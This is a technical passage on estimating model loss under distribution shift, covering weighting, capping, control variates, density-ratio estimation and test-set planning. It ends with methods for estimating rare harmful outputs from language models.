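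When they used weighting only to evaluate the shift found by the expansion, it also gave 0.863 on average, and the two methods' root-mean-square errors were nearly equal, at 0.0191 and 0.0192. So at this size of shift, the problem was using weighting to search. The remaining gap of about one point is probably selection bias too, because weighting is unbiased for a shift chosen in advance, and here the search used the same images as the evaluation. Evaluating on a second validation set would have removed that bias.

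One shift found with the expansion raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered lipstick use among young women from 92% to 87%. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length, which suggests that the classifier relied on these associations.

### Bias that grows with the shift

The expansion becomes less accurate as δ grows, and more data can't correct this. In the running example, raising the share of over-nineties from 1% to 50% adds 4.6 to the log-odds. Even when the error rates are known exactly, the expansion predicts a target error rate of about 15%, while the true rate is 25%.

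A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one when data are scarce. Suppose X is standard normal, the model is wrong whenever X exceeds 2, and the mean of X shifts from 0 to 2. The true error rate after the shift is 50%, and the expansion estimates it as 35% on average. With 1,000 examples, the expansion has a root-mean-square error of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for importance weighting. Above about 2,000 examples, importance weighting has the smaller error.

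Thams and colleagues repeated the face experiment with larger limits on the length of δ. The table gives average accuracies.

| Limit on δ | Expansion's shift: true | Expansion's shift: estimated by expansion | Expansion's shift: estimated by weighting | Weighting's shift: true | Weighting's shift: estimated by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 80% | 83% | 67% |
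| 6 | 74% | 71% | 72% | 75% | 46% |
| 8 | 68% | 60% | 66% | 67% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 47% | 63% | 60% | 13% |

At a limit of 10, the expansion's estimate is 18 points too low for the shift that the expansion finds. The weighted estimate is 47 points too low for the shift that weighting finds, although that shift is the more harmful of the two. Part of the 47-point error may come from gaps in the data, because the search minimised the plain weighted accuracy, which also falls when images with large weights are missing from the validation set.

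Finding the shift with the expansion and evaluating it by weighting was the most reliable combination, and its estimates were off by only one or two points throughout. But all the attributes were yes-or-no variables. With normally distributed variables and large shifts, the weighting step could have failed as it did for age.

A search over chosen parameters also leaves out any shift those parameters don't cover. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss can be misleadingly low as a result. In the face experiment, the shifts could make attributes more or less common, but they could not change the images of people with the same attributes, as a new camera might.

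### Later work

Several later methods change a model of the data directly instead of reweighting. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, study rules for choosing treatments. They argue that the expansion does not extend to these rules because it would require listing every treatment in every situation. They describe each uncertain variable with an equation, let its coefficients vary within a range, and use an optimiser to find the worst case. They report more accurate evaluations than traditional methods, especially when the range is wide. One way they set the range is to fit the equations to different subgroups, such as cities, and take the lowest and highest coefficients. Noise in those fits would widen the range through the same selection effect.

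*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) fits a causal model to a data set, strengthens or weakens a chosen relationship by a proportion δ, and generates new test data. It reports the smallest change that pushes performance below a threshold, much like stability but measured in δ instead of nats. Generating data avoids large weights, and the simulated test set can be as large as needed. But the result depends on the fitted equations, which are assumed to be linear with no unmeasured common causes. If the model is wrong, simulating more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

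Real shifted data provide a stronger test than simulations. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared predictions from artificially altered medical images with results on real images from different scanners and patient groups. In one set of comparisons, the method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 83% of model and shift combinations. This supports using it to look for weaknesses, though predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting its size.

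Searching for the worst shift is unnecessary once a shift has happened and the new inputs are available. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's current performance by reproducing the observed changes on older data with known outcomes. It separates changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because the two can look alike in the inputs. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, this separation generally improved the estimates of current performance and of the gain from repairing the faults.

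## Lowering the variance on a fixed test set

The second-order expansion lowers the variance but adds some bias. An evaluator who has one known target and can't enlarge the test set can do the same by capping the weights. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) calls capping the most prominent way to reduce the variance apart from self-normalising. Other methods add little or no bias, but they need extra information, such as inputs from the target or knowledge of what affects the loss.

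### Capping the weights

Choose a cap M and replace every larger weight with M:

capped estimate = (1/n) × Σ min(w(zᵢ), M) × ℓ(zᵢ)

Write (w − M)₊ for the amount by which a weight exceeds the cap, or zero if it does not. The capped estimate leaves that amount out, so on average it is too low by

E_P[(w − M)₊ × ℓ]

To bound the variance, note that min(w, M) is at most M and also at most w, so its square is at most M × w. Therefore

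variance ≤ (1/n) × E_P[M × w × ℓ²] = (M/n) × E_Q[ℓ²]

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, derives both results. The bound on the variance holds even when the uncapped estimate has infinite variance.

For a normal distribution shifted by three standard deviations, with 10,000 test examples and a loss of 1 everywhere, the true loss is 1 and the uncapped standard error is 0.90. Capping the weights at 100 reduces the standard error to at most 0.10, and the exact value is 0.05. But the weights exceed 100 for all examples above 3.04, a region that contains 49% of the target distribution and only 0.12% of the source. With their weights capped at 100, those examples contribute 0.12 to the estimate instead of 0.49, so the capped estimate is too low by about 0.37.

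| Cap M | Too low by, on average | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last row exaggerates the benefit of capping, because the 0.90 comes mostly from rare test sets with enormous weights. The largest of 10,000 source values is typically about 3.8, and 79% of the target lies below that. A typical uncapped estimate is therefore around 0.8, closer to the truth than the 0.63 that a cap of 100 gives on average.

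Losses are not negative, so capping the weights always lowers the estimated loss on average, which makes the model look better. If the estimate is of a reward instead, the same downward bias makes the model look worse. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives an example in which the nonzero weights exceed the cap, and capping underestimates the reward of nearly every decision rule.

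If the weights are fully normalised, an evaluator can bound this bias. The weights average 1, so the average amount removed is 1 minus the average capped weight. For losses between 0 and 1, apart from sampling error,

capped estimate ≤ L ≤ capped estimate + (1 − average capped weight)

With a cap of 100, this range runs from 0.63 to 1. It is wide, but both ends have small standard errors.

### Choosing the cap

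Ionides recommends a cap of √n as a good general choice, which is 100 for 10,000 examples. In his example, where the target is a normal distribution wider than the source, this rule did almost as well as the best possible cap with 1,000 test examples. It does much worse for the shift of three standard deviations, where the best cap is over 1,000. The rule describes how the cap should grow with n but doesn't account for how large the weights are.

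Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, include the size of the shift. For losses between 0 and 1 and a finite chi-square divergence, they prove that with 95% confidence

error ≤ √(2c × (1 + chi-square)/n) + c × M/(3n) + (1 + chi-square)/M

where c = ln(2/0.05), or about 3.7. The last term bounds the bias and falls as M rises, while the middle term grows. Their sum is smallest at

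M = √(3n × (1 + chi-square)/c)

For the shift of three standard deviations, this formula gives a cap of about 8,100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.28. That error is lower than the √n rule's, but the guarantee only limits the error to 4.4, which is no use for a loss between 0 and 1. In the running example, the formula gives a cap of 143, which would change nothing because the largest weight is 50.

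The theoretical case for a cap is stronger when an evaluator needs high confidence. In the guarantee for the uncapped estimate, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence at the same error takes 50 times as many examples. With the recommended cap, it takes about twice as many. Liang and colleagues also prove that, for some sources and targets, the number of examples the uncapped estimate needs does grow at the faster rate.

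Another approach uses the test set to choose the cap. Ionides estimates the squared bias and the variance for each possible M, then picks the M with the smallest total. This worked well in his examples, even where the uncapped variance was infinite. But like the measured standard error, the estimated bias looks small when the heaviest examples are missing from the test set, so the rule can pick a cap that is far too low.

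*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) caps the product of weight and loss rather than the weight alone, and gives a way to choose the cap from the data, with finite-sample guarantees. The two methods are identical for pass/fail losses. For other losses, Ionides prefers to cap only the weight, because capping the product also reduces the largest losses, which may contribute much of the average.

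Capping the weights helps little in the running example. Even the best cap, about 40, lowers the root-mean-square error only from 10.0 percentage points to 8.9. The heavily weighted patients make up half of the target, so any cap low enough to reduce the variance much also removes a large part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Pareto smoothing does not suit this example either, because the weights take only two values.

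### Using the known average of the weights

The weights average exactly 1 under the source. If their average in a test set is 1.3, the set has too many heavily weighted examples, and an evaluator can correct the estimate for that:

controlled estimate = (1/n) × Σ [w(zᵢ) × ℓ(zᵢ) − β × (w(zᵢ) − 1)]

The added term has mean zero for any fixed β, so the estimate stays unbiased. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate. The best β is the covariance of w × ℓ with w, divided by the variance of w. This choice multiplies the estimate's variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between w × ℓ and w.

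In the running example, the best β is 0.40, which lowers the standard deviation from 10.0 points to 7.8. Self-normalising gives 8.1 because, in large samples, it amounts to setting β to the target loss of 0.25. For the model that makes no mistakes on over-nineties, self-normalising nearly doubled the standard deviation. The best β for that model is close to zero, so the controlled estimate avoids this increase.

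With two groups and a β fitted by least squares, the controlled estimate is half the error rate among over-nineties plus half the error rate among everyone else. These shares stay the same whether the test set has seven over-nineties or thirteen. But the error rate among over-nineties is still imprecise because it is measured on about ten patients, and knowing the average weight does not make it more precise.

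An evaluator has to estimate β from the same test set, which adds a bias of order 1/n. This bias is usually small, but a large shift makes β hard to estimate because both the covariance and the variance depend on the examples with the largest weights.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, tested the method on the related task of choosing how strongly to regularise a linear classifier, using weighted losses on held-out data. They then measured the chosen classifier's loss on the target. In simulations with 50 source examples, the control variate made almost no difference on average over 100,000 repetitions. But in the tenth of data sets with the most variable weights, the ordinary weighted estimate led to clearly worse classifiers, while the controlled estimate did not. On weather data for predicting high-ozone days, the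 controlled estimate led to better classifiers overall and in the worst tenth.

These experiments measure how good the chosen setting is, not how accurately its loss is estimated. Noisy estimates can still lead to a good choice if their errors affect all the settings alike.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, used the weights as a control variate when adjusting the confidence of image classifiers for a new kind of image. In one shift, from artistic to product images, the gap between confidence and accuracy after adjustment fell from 12.1 points to 9.6, and its standard deviation over repeated runs from 2.5 to 1.5.

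They shrink the weights by raising each to a power λ between 0 and 1, but then treat the average as still 1. Shrunken weights average less than 1 unless all the weights are equal. For a shift of three standard deviations and λ = ½, the average is 0.32, so a correction towards 1 would add its own bias.

### Predicting the loss

An evaluator who has target inputs without outcomes can use more than the average weight. Fit a regression m that predicts the model's loss from the inputs, using separate data. Then average the predictions over the target inputs and use the weighted test set to correct them:

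doubly robust estimate = average of m over target inputs + (1/n) × Σ w(zᵢ) × (ℓ(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ))

This estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights are exact, for any m, or the predictions are exact on average, even with the wrong weights.

The variance now depends on the squared residual (ℓ − m)² instead of the squared loss, so the method helps only as far as the inputs predict the loss. In the running example, if m gives each age group its true error rate, the standard deviation falls from 10.0 points to 7.8. This is the same as with the control variate, because m still does not identify which over-nineties the model will get wrong. If a recorded attribute did identify them, the residuals for that group would be zero, and the standard deviation would be half a point, plus the sampling error from a limited number of target inputs. But ten patients are very few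 to learn that rule from.

If the test set contains no over-nineties, the second term cannot correct the predictions for half of the target. Suppose all 100 patients in a test set are younger and the model is wrong on 10% of them. A regression fitted to similar patients would probably predict about 10% for the over-nineties too. The estimate would be 10%, with a measured standard error of about 1.5 points, while the true error rate is 25%. The variance is lower only because the regression extrapolates from younger patients to the over-nineties.

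When both the weights and the predictions contain errors, the bias is

E_P[(estimated w − w) × (μ − m)]

where μ is the true average loss given the inputs. A product of two small errors is very small, which is the main attraction of the method. Under a large shift, however, both errors are likely to be largest in the same place, where the source has few examples. Suppose an evaluator estimates the weight of over-nineties as 25 instead of 50 and predicts an error rate of 10% for them instead of 40%. Reweighting alone then gives 15%, prediction alone gives 10%, and the combination gives 17.5%. The combination is the best of the three and is still well short of 25%.

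Capping can be combined with prediction. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) adapts an earlier method that drops the correction for examples whose weight exceeds a threshold and uses only the prediction for them. It chooses the threshold by minimising an upper bound on the mean squared error. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) keeps the correction but limits the weights from above and below.

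Ordinary capping is equivalent to predicting a loss of zero for the weight it removes. A regression will usually predict that loss more accurately, but we can't confirm this from the test set where examples are missing.

### Weighting on a few attributes

Much of the variance can come from differences between source and target that have no effect on the model's loss. An evaluator can leave them out by computing weights from a few attributes A instead of the whole example:

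v(a) = Q(A = a)/P(A = a)

To see how v relates to the full weight, add up the target probability of all examples with attributes a. Each example contributes its source probability times w, so the total is P(A = a) times the average of w among source examples with those attributes. Therefore

v(A) = E_P[w | A]

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

E_P[v²] ≤ E_P[w²]

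Coarser weights can therefore never raise the average squared weight. The drop equals the average variance of w among examples with the same attributes.

In the earlier example of 100 features that each shift by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight was 7 × 10¹⁰. If only four of the features affect the loss, weighting on those four alone reduces the average to 2.7, the same as for a single feature that shifts by one standard deviation.

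This requires the average loss among examples with the same attributes to be equal in source and target. Otherwise the estimate is too low by

E_P[cov(w, ℓ | A)]

The bias is the average covariance between the full weight and the loss among examples with the same attributes. For example, if people over ninety in the target are frailer than those in the test set, adding frailty to the attributes would remove the bias but increase the variance.

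Attribute weights also relax the need for coverage. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, where the source and target never overlap in one feature, but that feature has no effect on the loss. Every test example then has a full weight of zero, so the estimated loss is zero for any model. Weighting only on the other feature gives the right estimate.

### Mandoline

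Mandoline, the method Chen and colleagues built on this idea, asks users to write simple yes-or-no rules that describe how the data may have changed. For text, a rule might check whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method then works in three steps:

1. Split the labelled source data in two and apply the rules to both parts and to the unlabelled target data.
2. Use the first part to fit weights that depend only on the rules' answers, so that the reweighted source resembles the target. Users can also state how often each rule is wrong.
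3. Apply the weights to the model's results on the second part.

Chen and colleagues separate the error into four parts. Two are biases, which come from changes the rules miss and from wrong beliefs about how accurate the rules are. The other two are sampling errors, which come from fitting the weights and from averaging the results. More data reduces only the sampling errors.

They compared Mandoline with unweighted source accuracy and with weights from a classifier trained on the full features. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

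| Source and target | Unweighted | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1% blurry to 30% blurry (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, one genre to many (8 models) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The first result is a best case for Mandoline, because Chen and colleagues created the shift by changing the share of blurry images and used blurriness as the only attribute. Classifier weights did better on the comments. The sentence pairs are a harder test, because nobody knew everything that had changed. Mandoline's largest error over the eight models was 5.9 points, against 17.9 for classifier weights, and it correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall for seven of them.

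For the sentence pairs, the rules used the model's own predictions and its uncertainty. That assumes the model is right equally often at a given level of confidence in both data sets, which is often false under a shift. Wang and colleagues adjusted image classifiers' confidence using labelled source data, but the adjusted confidence still differed from accuracy on the target by 16.8 points on average.

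The choice of rules also made a large difference when Chen and colleagues built a target from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. They moved 1% of HANS into the source so that the source had some relevant examples. With only a rule that detected shared words, the average error was 16.9 points. Adding rules for contradictions, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell source from target reduced it to 0.6.

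### When the weights come from a classifier

That classifier was useful because the source contained both HANS examples and others, and it separated them perfectly. But a classifier that perfectly separates the whole source from the whole target gives useless weights.

When the classifier is trained on equal numbers of source and target examples, an example's weight is (1 − p)/p, where p is the classifier's probability that the example came from the source. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, p is close to 1 for every source example, so every test example's weight is close to zero, and so is the plain estimate. Self-normalising divides by the tiny sum of these weights, so the result depends on the relative sizes of odds that are all nearly zero.

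Training barely constrains those odds. Suppose two normal distributions differ by a KL divergence of 20 nats, so that a typical source example has a log-weight of −20. A classifier that gives the correct log-weight has a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ on that example. If it gave −10 instead, its loss would rise only to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the weight would be 22,000 times too large.

In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) called this the density-chasm problem and found that it appeared above roughly 20 nats. In one example, they compared a normal distribution with another a million times narrower. The classifier had the correct form and only one parameter to fit, yet 10,000 samples from each distribution gave a poor estimate. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

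Large weights are hard to estimate even when the classifier is far from perfect. A weight of 50 corresponds to p of about 2%, but if the classifier outputs 1% instead, the weight becomes 99. Wang and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the weights can be as large as (M + 1)⁴ times that of the classifier's probabilities, where M is the largest weight.

Still, 20 nats is far past the point where a weighted loss estimate usually fails. The estimate would need about 500 million test examples by the exp(KL) threshold, even with exact weights. With 1,000 examples, the largest divergence it could handle is about 7 nats. At smaller divergences, a flexible classifier can also separate two small samples perfectly by memorising them, even though the distributions overlap. Better methods for estimating weights can correct that kind of failure.

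### Bridging distributions

Rhodes and colleagues estimate a large ratio as a product of smaller ones. They create intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the target p₀ and the source p_m, and use

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_(m−1)/p_m)

The method creates each intermediate data set by pairing random target and source examples and mixing each pair, either by combining their values or by swapping some of their features. A separate classification task then estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions. Splitting the 20-nat shift between two normal distributions into five equal steps leaves only 0.8 nats per step, so no classifier can easily separate neighbouring distributions. In the paper's experiments, the method accurately estimated divergences above 30 nats.

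The estimated log-weight is now a sum of several estimates, and *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that each adds its own error. Training and use also don't match, because an evaluator weighting a source example needs every ratio at that example, including those trained only on data close to the target. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful in their experiments but said it needed more analysis.

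Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, argue that bridging makes training easier but leaves the problem in place when the estimator is used. They study the average log-ratio of two distributions under a third, and prove a minimum width for any confidence interval that is valid whatever the third distribution is. This minimum grows with the divergence between the first two distributions, even if the evaluator knows both exactly. They acknowledge that the bound is weak. For the 20-nat example and 1,000 samples, it requires a width of only 0.04 nats. Adding samples from the third distribution to the training data reduced the error on their benchmarks.

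Most other recent work replaces the separate steps with a continuous path. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) explains that the original method has to train a network for every step, and that too few steps leave part of the chasm in place. Continuous methods instead learn how fast the log-density at each point changes along the path, and add up those changes to get the log-ratio. Several papers improve on parts of this:

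- *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) makes training simpler. It reports more accurate ratios than an earlier continuous method, with each training step taking about 5 milliseconds instead of 15.
- *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) adds random noise along the path so that the intermediate distributions cover more of the space between source and target.
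- *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the repeated calculations along the path with a single step, because accurate ratios were slow to compute.

A small test set can be inadequate even when the ratios are accurate. One test in the paper on conditional paths uses normal distributions whose means differ by four standard deviations in every dimension. Even with a single dimension and exact weights, 1,000 source examples would give almost no information about the target loss. Adding noise along the path does not help, because the intermediate examples have no measured losses and the evaluator still averages over the original test set.

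### Regions with no test examples

The earlier test set has 100 patients, none over ninety, and the model is wrong on ten of them. An evaluator with the exact weights would give every patient a weight of 0.505.

The plain estimate is 5%, and capping the weights at any value above 0.505 leaves it unchanged. The controlled estimate is 5% plus 0.495 × β, but the evaluator cannot estimate the best β from the test set because all the weights are equal. The doubly robust estimate is 5% plus half of whatever error rate the regression predicts for over-nineties. Leaving age out of the weights gives 10%, which assumes that the model does equally well on both groups. Bridging could at most recover the weights the evaluator already has.

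These estimates differ only in the error rate they assign to patients over ninety. The test set gives no reason to prefer any of them, because it is consistent with any value of that rate from 0% to 100%. The target error rate could therefore be anywhere between 5% and 55%, even ignoring sampling error among the younger patients.

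## Planning how much test data to collect, and from where

Only tests on patients over ninety can narrow the range between 5% and 55%. With a hundred such patients, the standard error of that group's error rate would be at most five percentage points. An evaluator who anticipates the shift can collect data on these patients from the start.

### From a shift to a sample size

The rules from earlier sections can be combined into a procedure:

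1. State the shifts of concern. They might be one known target, a changing mix of known categories, any subpopulation above a certain size, or everything within a divergence ball.
2. Compute the weights, or find an upper limit on them. In the running example, no weight exceeds 50 and the average squared weight is 25.25.
3. Choose the error to tolerate. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the standard error should be at most half the gap between the expected loss and the loss that would change the decision.
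4. Read the number of tests off the table.
5. Check that number on a pilot sample before collecting the rest.

In the table, ε is the tolerated standard error, and the examples use ε = 0.05. Every row assumes that losses are between 0 and 1, that the test data's distribution covers the whole target distribution, and that the average loss given the variables used for weighting is the same in both.

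| Shift | Tests needed | Example | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known target | (1 + chi-square)/ε² | 10,100 for over-nineties going from 1% to 50% | Known weights with a finite average square |
| One known target, bare minimum | exp(KL) | 3,700 for the records with 100 features | Log-weights cluster around their average; the model could fail anywhere |
| Any subpopulation of share α or more | 1/(α × ε²) | 8,000 for α = 5% | Large sample; an accurate regression if attributes define the subpopulations |
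| KL ball of radius ρ, bare minimum | 3 × exp(ρ) | 445 for ρ = 5 | The model could fail on any event of probability exp(−ρ) |
| Any mix of k categories, tested equally | k/(4 × ε²) | 2,000 for k = 20 | The evaluator can sample within each category |

A test set smaller than one of the bare minimums can't support any guarantee, and a larger one may still be too small. At a KL radius of only 1, ruling out a worst-case loss of 10% takes 1.7 million passes. If the table lists more tests than the evaluator can collect, the evaluator has to describe the shift more narrowly or draw the tests from somewhere else.

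The formula in the first row gives enough tests for even the worst possible model, so a pilot can show that fewer are needed. With the true error rates in the running example, about 4,000 tests would be enough, rather than 10,100. But a pilot with four mistakes among ten over-nineties is consistent with any error rate from 12% to 74% in that group, and planning for 74% requires about 7,300 tests.

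The evaluator also has to check in the pilot whether the source includes the heavily weighted examples. A pilot of 200 source patients has a 13% chance of including nobody over ninety, and the evaluator would then see no sign that the group was missing. Adding a pilot of unlabelled target examples is safer, because about half of 200 target patients would be over ninety and the evaluator could hardly overlook them.

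### What a label from the target is worth

When target examples can be labelled but the labels are expensive, the effective sample size can be used to compare the cost of source and target labels. If a normally distributed feature shifts by two standard deviations, the average squared weight is exp(4), or about 55, so 10,000 labelled source examples are about as useful for estimating the target loss as 183 labelled target examples. Labelling target examples is therefore cheaper unless each label costs more than 55 times as much as a source label. The break-even ratio is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and 8,100 for three.

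These ratios are only as accurate as the effective sample size formula, which ignores the losses. They also leave out two advantages of target labels, which need no weights and don't depend on the average loss staying the same between source and target.

They can even test that assumption, though only weakly with 183 labels. At an error rate of 25%, each of the two estimates would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so only a gap of nine points or more between them would be convincing.

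Reweighting is still the better choice when the target doesn't exist yet, as with a testing policy that a hospital is only considering, or when outcomes take years to arrive. It also lets one labelled test set serve many targets, since each target needs only new weights.

### Drawing the tests from a different mix

An evaluator who can choose which examples to label can avoid large weights. In the running example, if 500 of the 1,000 tests go to patients over ninety, the test set has the same mix as the target, every weight is 1, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 10 percentage points to 1.3. That is slightly better than the 1.4 points from 1,000 random target patients, because the number of patients over ninety no longer varies by chance.

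The standard deviation of the estimate for the original population rises from 1.0 to 1.3 points, because only half the tests now go to the younger patients who make up 99% of that population. This loss of precision seems acceptable. The evaluator would have to look through about 50,000 records to find 500 people over ninety, but checking an age usually takes much less work than establishing a diagnosis.

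If the target mix is unknown, the natural choice is to test every category equally. With k categories, each makes up 1/k of the test set, so a category with share q in the target gets weight q/(1/k), or k × q. Since q is at most 1, no weight exceeds k for any target mix. The hardest target consists of a single category, for which the evaluator has n/k tests. The standard error of a pass/fail rate is then at most 1/(2√(n/k)), which gives the last row of the table.

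The same idea works without categories. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing the sampling distribution by minimising its KL divergence from the target. For several equally plausible targets, an equal mixture of them minimises the average divergence. With m targets in the mixture, no importance weight exceeds m.

This works only while the list is short. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and testing all of them equally raises the cap to 1,024. Equal testing also doesn't correct for shifts inside a category. If people over ninety in the target are frailer than those in the test set, a sample of 500 from the test set gives a precise estimate of the error rate for the less frail group, which may differ from the rate in the target.

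A pilot can refine the split by estimating the standard deviation of the losses in each category. For a known target, the estimate is most precise when each category's number of tests is proportional to its target share times that standard deviation. In the running example, that means giving 62% of the tests to over-nineties instead of half, which lowers the estimate's standard deviation only from 1.28 points to 1.25. Following the pilot too closely can do harm that outweighs this gain. A category with no failures among its first ten tests has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it would get no more tests under this rule, although its true error rate could easily be 20%. Each category therefore needs a minimum number of tests, regardless of the pilot's results.

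### Failures too rare to wait for

Stratifying helps when the evaluator knows where the model might fail. If a failure happens once in a billion runs and nobody knows which runs, the evaluator needs a way to steer the sampling towards it.

Multilevel splitting does this in stages. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. The evaluator sets levels of the score so that about a tenth of the runs that pass one level also reach the next. At each level, the evaluator discards the runs below it, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them above the level. With nine such levels, the probability of passing them all is about one in a billion. In the adaptive version, the evaluator uses the runs' scores to set the levels, for instance by placing each one at the score that the highest-scoring tenth exceed.

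If each level uses 1,000 runs and the copies behave like independent runs, the relative standard error is about 28% after 9,000 runs. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs to reach the same error. In practice, copies resemble the runs they were copied from, so the gain is smaller. The gain also depends on how well the score predicts failure.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to partly written responses. They periodically sort the unfinished responses into bins, copy or drop responses until each bin holds about the same number, and divide each bin's total probability equally among its members. Every token still comes from the original model, so the weights involve no likelihood ratios, and the estimate is unbiased however the bins are chosen.

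One experiment estimated how often a very small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of one prompt. A reference run of about a million samples produced only 13 toxic stories, a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the importance-weighted estimator averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, which is about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples. It returned zero in 2.9% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would do so about 84% of the time.

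Whether the method helped depended on the choice of bins. The best versions grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a toxicity score. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words.

The alternative is importance sampling, which draws responses from a model that fails more often and reweights them to the original model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build such a model by pushing a language model's internal activations in a direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. To limit the variation in the product of token ratios, they can sample only the first part of a response from the unsafe model and the rest from the original, so the later ratios are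 all 1.

They report matching the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimating harm probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures, because the reference values come from 10,000 direct samples per question. A failure with probability 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many samples, and they exclude questions where it never appeared.

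In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to fail more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this mostly on a simple event, the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a response. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, around 1,100 samples gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth at least 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Training used another 38,400 responses, but the method still reduced total computation by a factor of more than 800.

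These results are easier to trust than most because the true probabilities were available. At each position in an ordinary response, the model assigns a probability to the target token, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every response. An evaluator who can calculate the probability of failure this way should average the probabilities instead of counting failures, but nobody knows how to calculate it for harmful behaviour in general.

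Yang and colleagues use the observed effective sample size to adjust their training penalty, but they warn that a high value doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, because training may have missed a way of failing. Other methods have trouble finding any failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes a series of small edits to a response, accepting or rejecting each one. When Yang and colleagues tried this method with somewhat more computation than their own method used, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

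Even a source centred on the most likely failure can lose precision as failures get rarer. In the small-noise problems that Li and colleagues study, the relative error of the estimate from such a source doubles each time the noise variance falls by a factor of sixteen. Adding a control variate based on the shape of the failure region stops this growth. This method needs gradients and a single most likely way to fail, but language models can fail in many different ways.

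Test data collected to study one failure may also be useless for another. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Two methods that steer towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely sampled the stories that now counted as toxic. Most versions of the splitting method were off by only 1% or 2%. An evaluator who expects the definition of harm to change should keep some tests drawn from the unmodified model.

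### Rare inputs and forecasts

All these methods keep the prompt fixed and look for rare responses. When the way people use a model shifts, rare prompts matter too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's most likely output, for probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. It applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations, using a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. The estimate therefore depends on how accurate that distribution is far out in the tail, where there were no inputs to fit it to.

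On transformers with one, two and four layers, importance sampling over the inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting was less biased than an older method that tends to overestimate. It did better or about as well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, but the older method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. That heavier penalty may be right for a safety test, so the evaluator should decide on the penalties before choosing an estimator.

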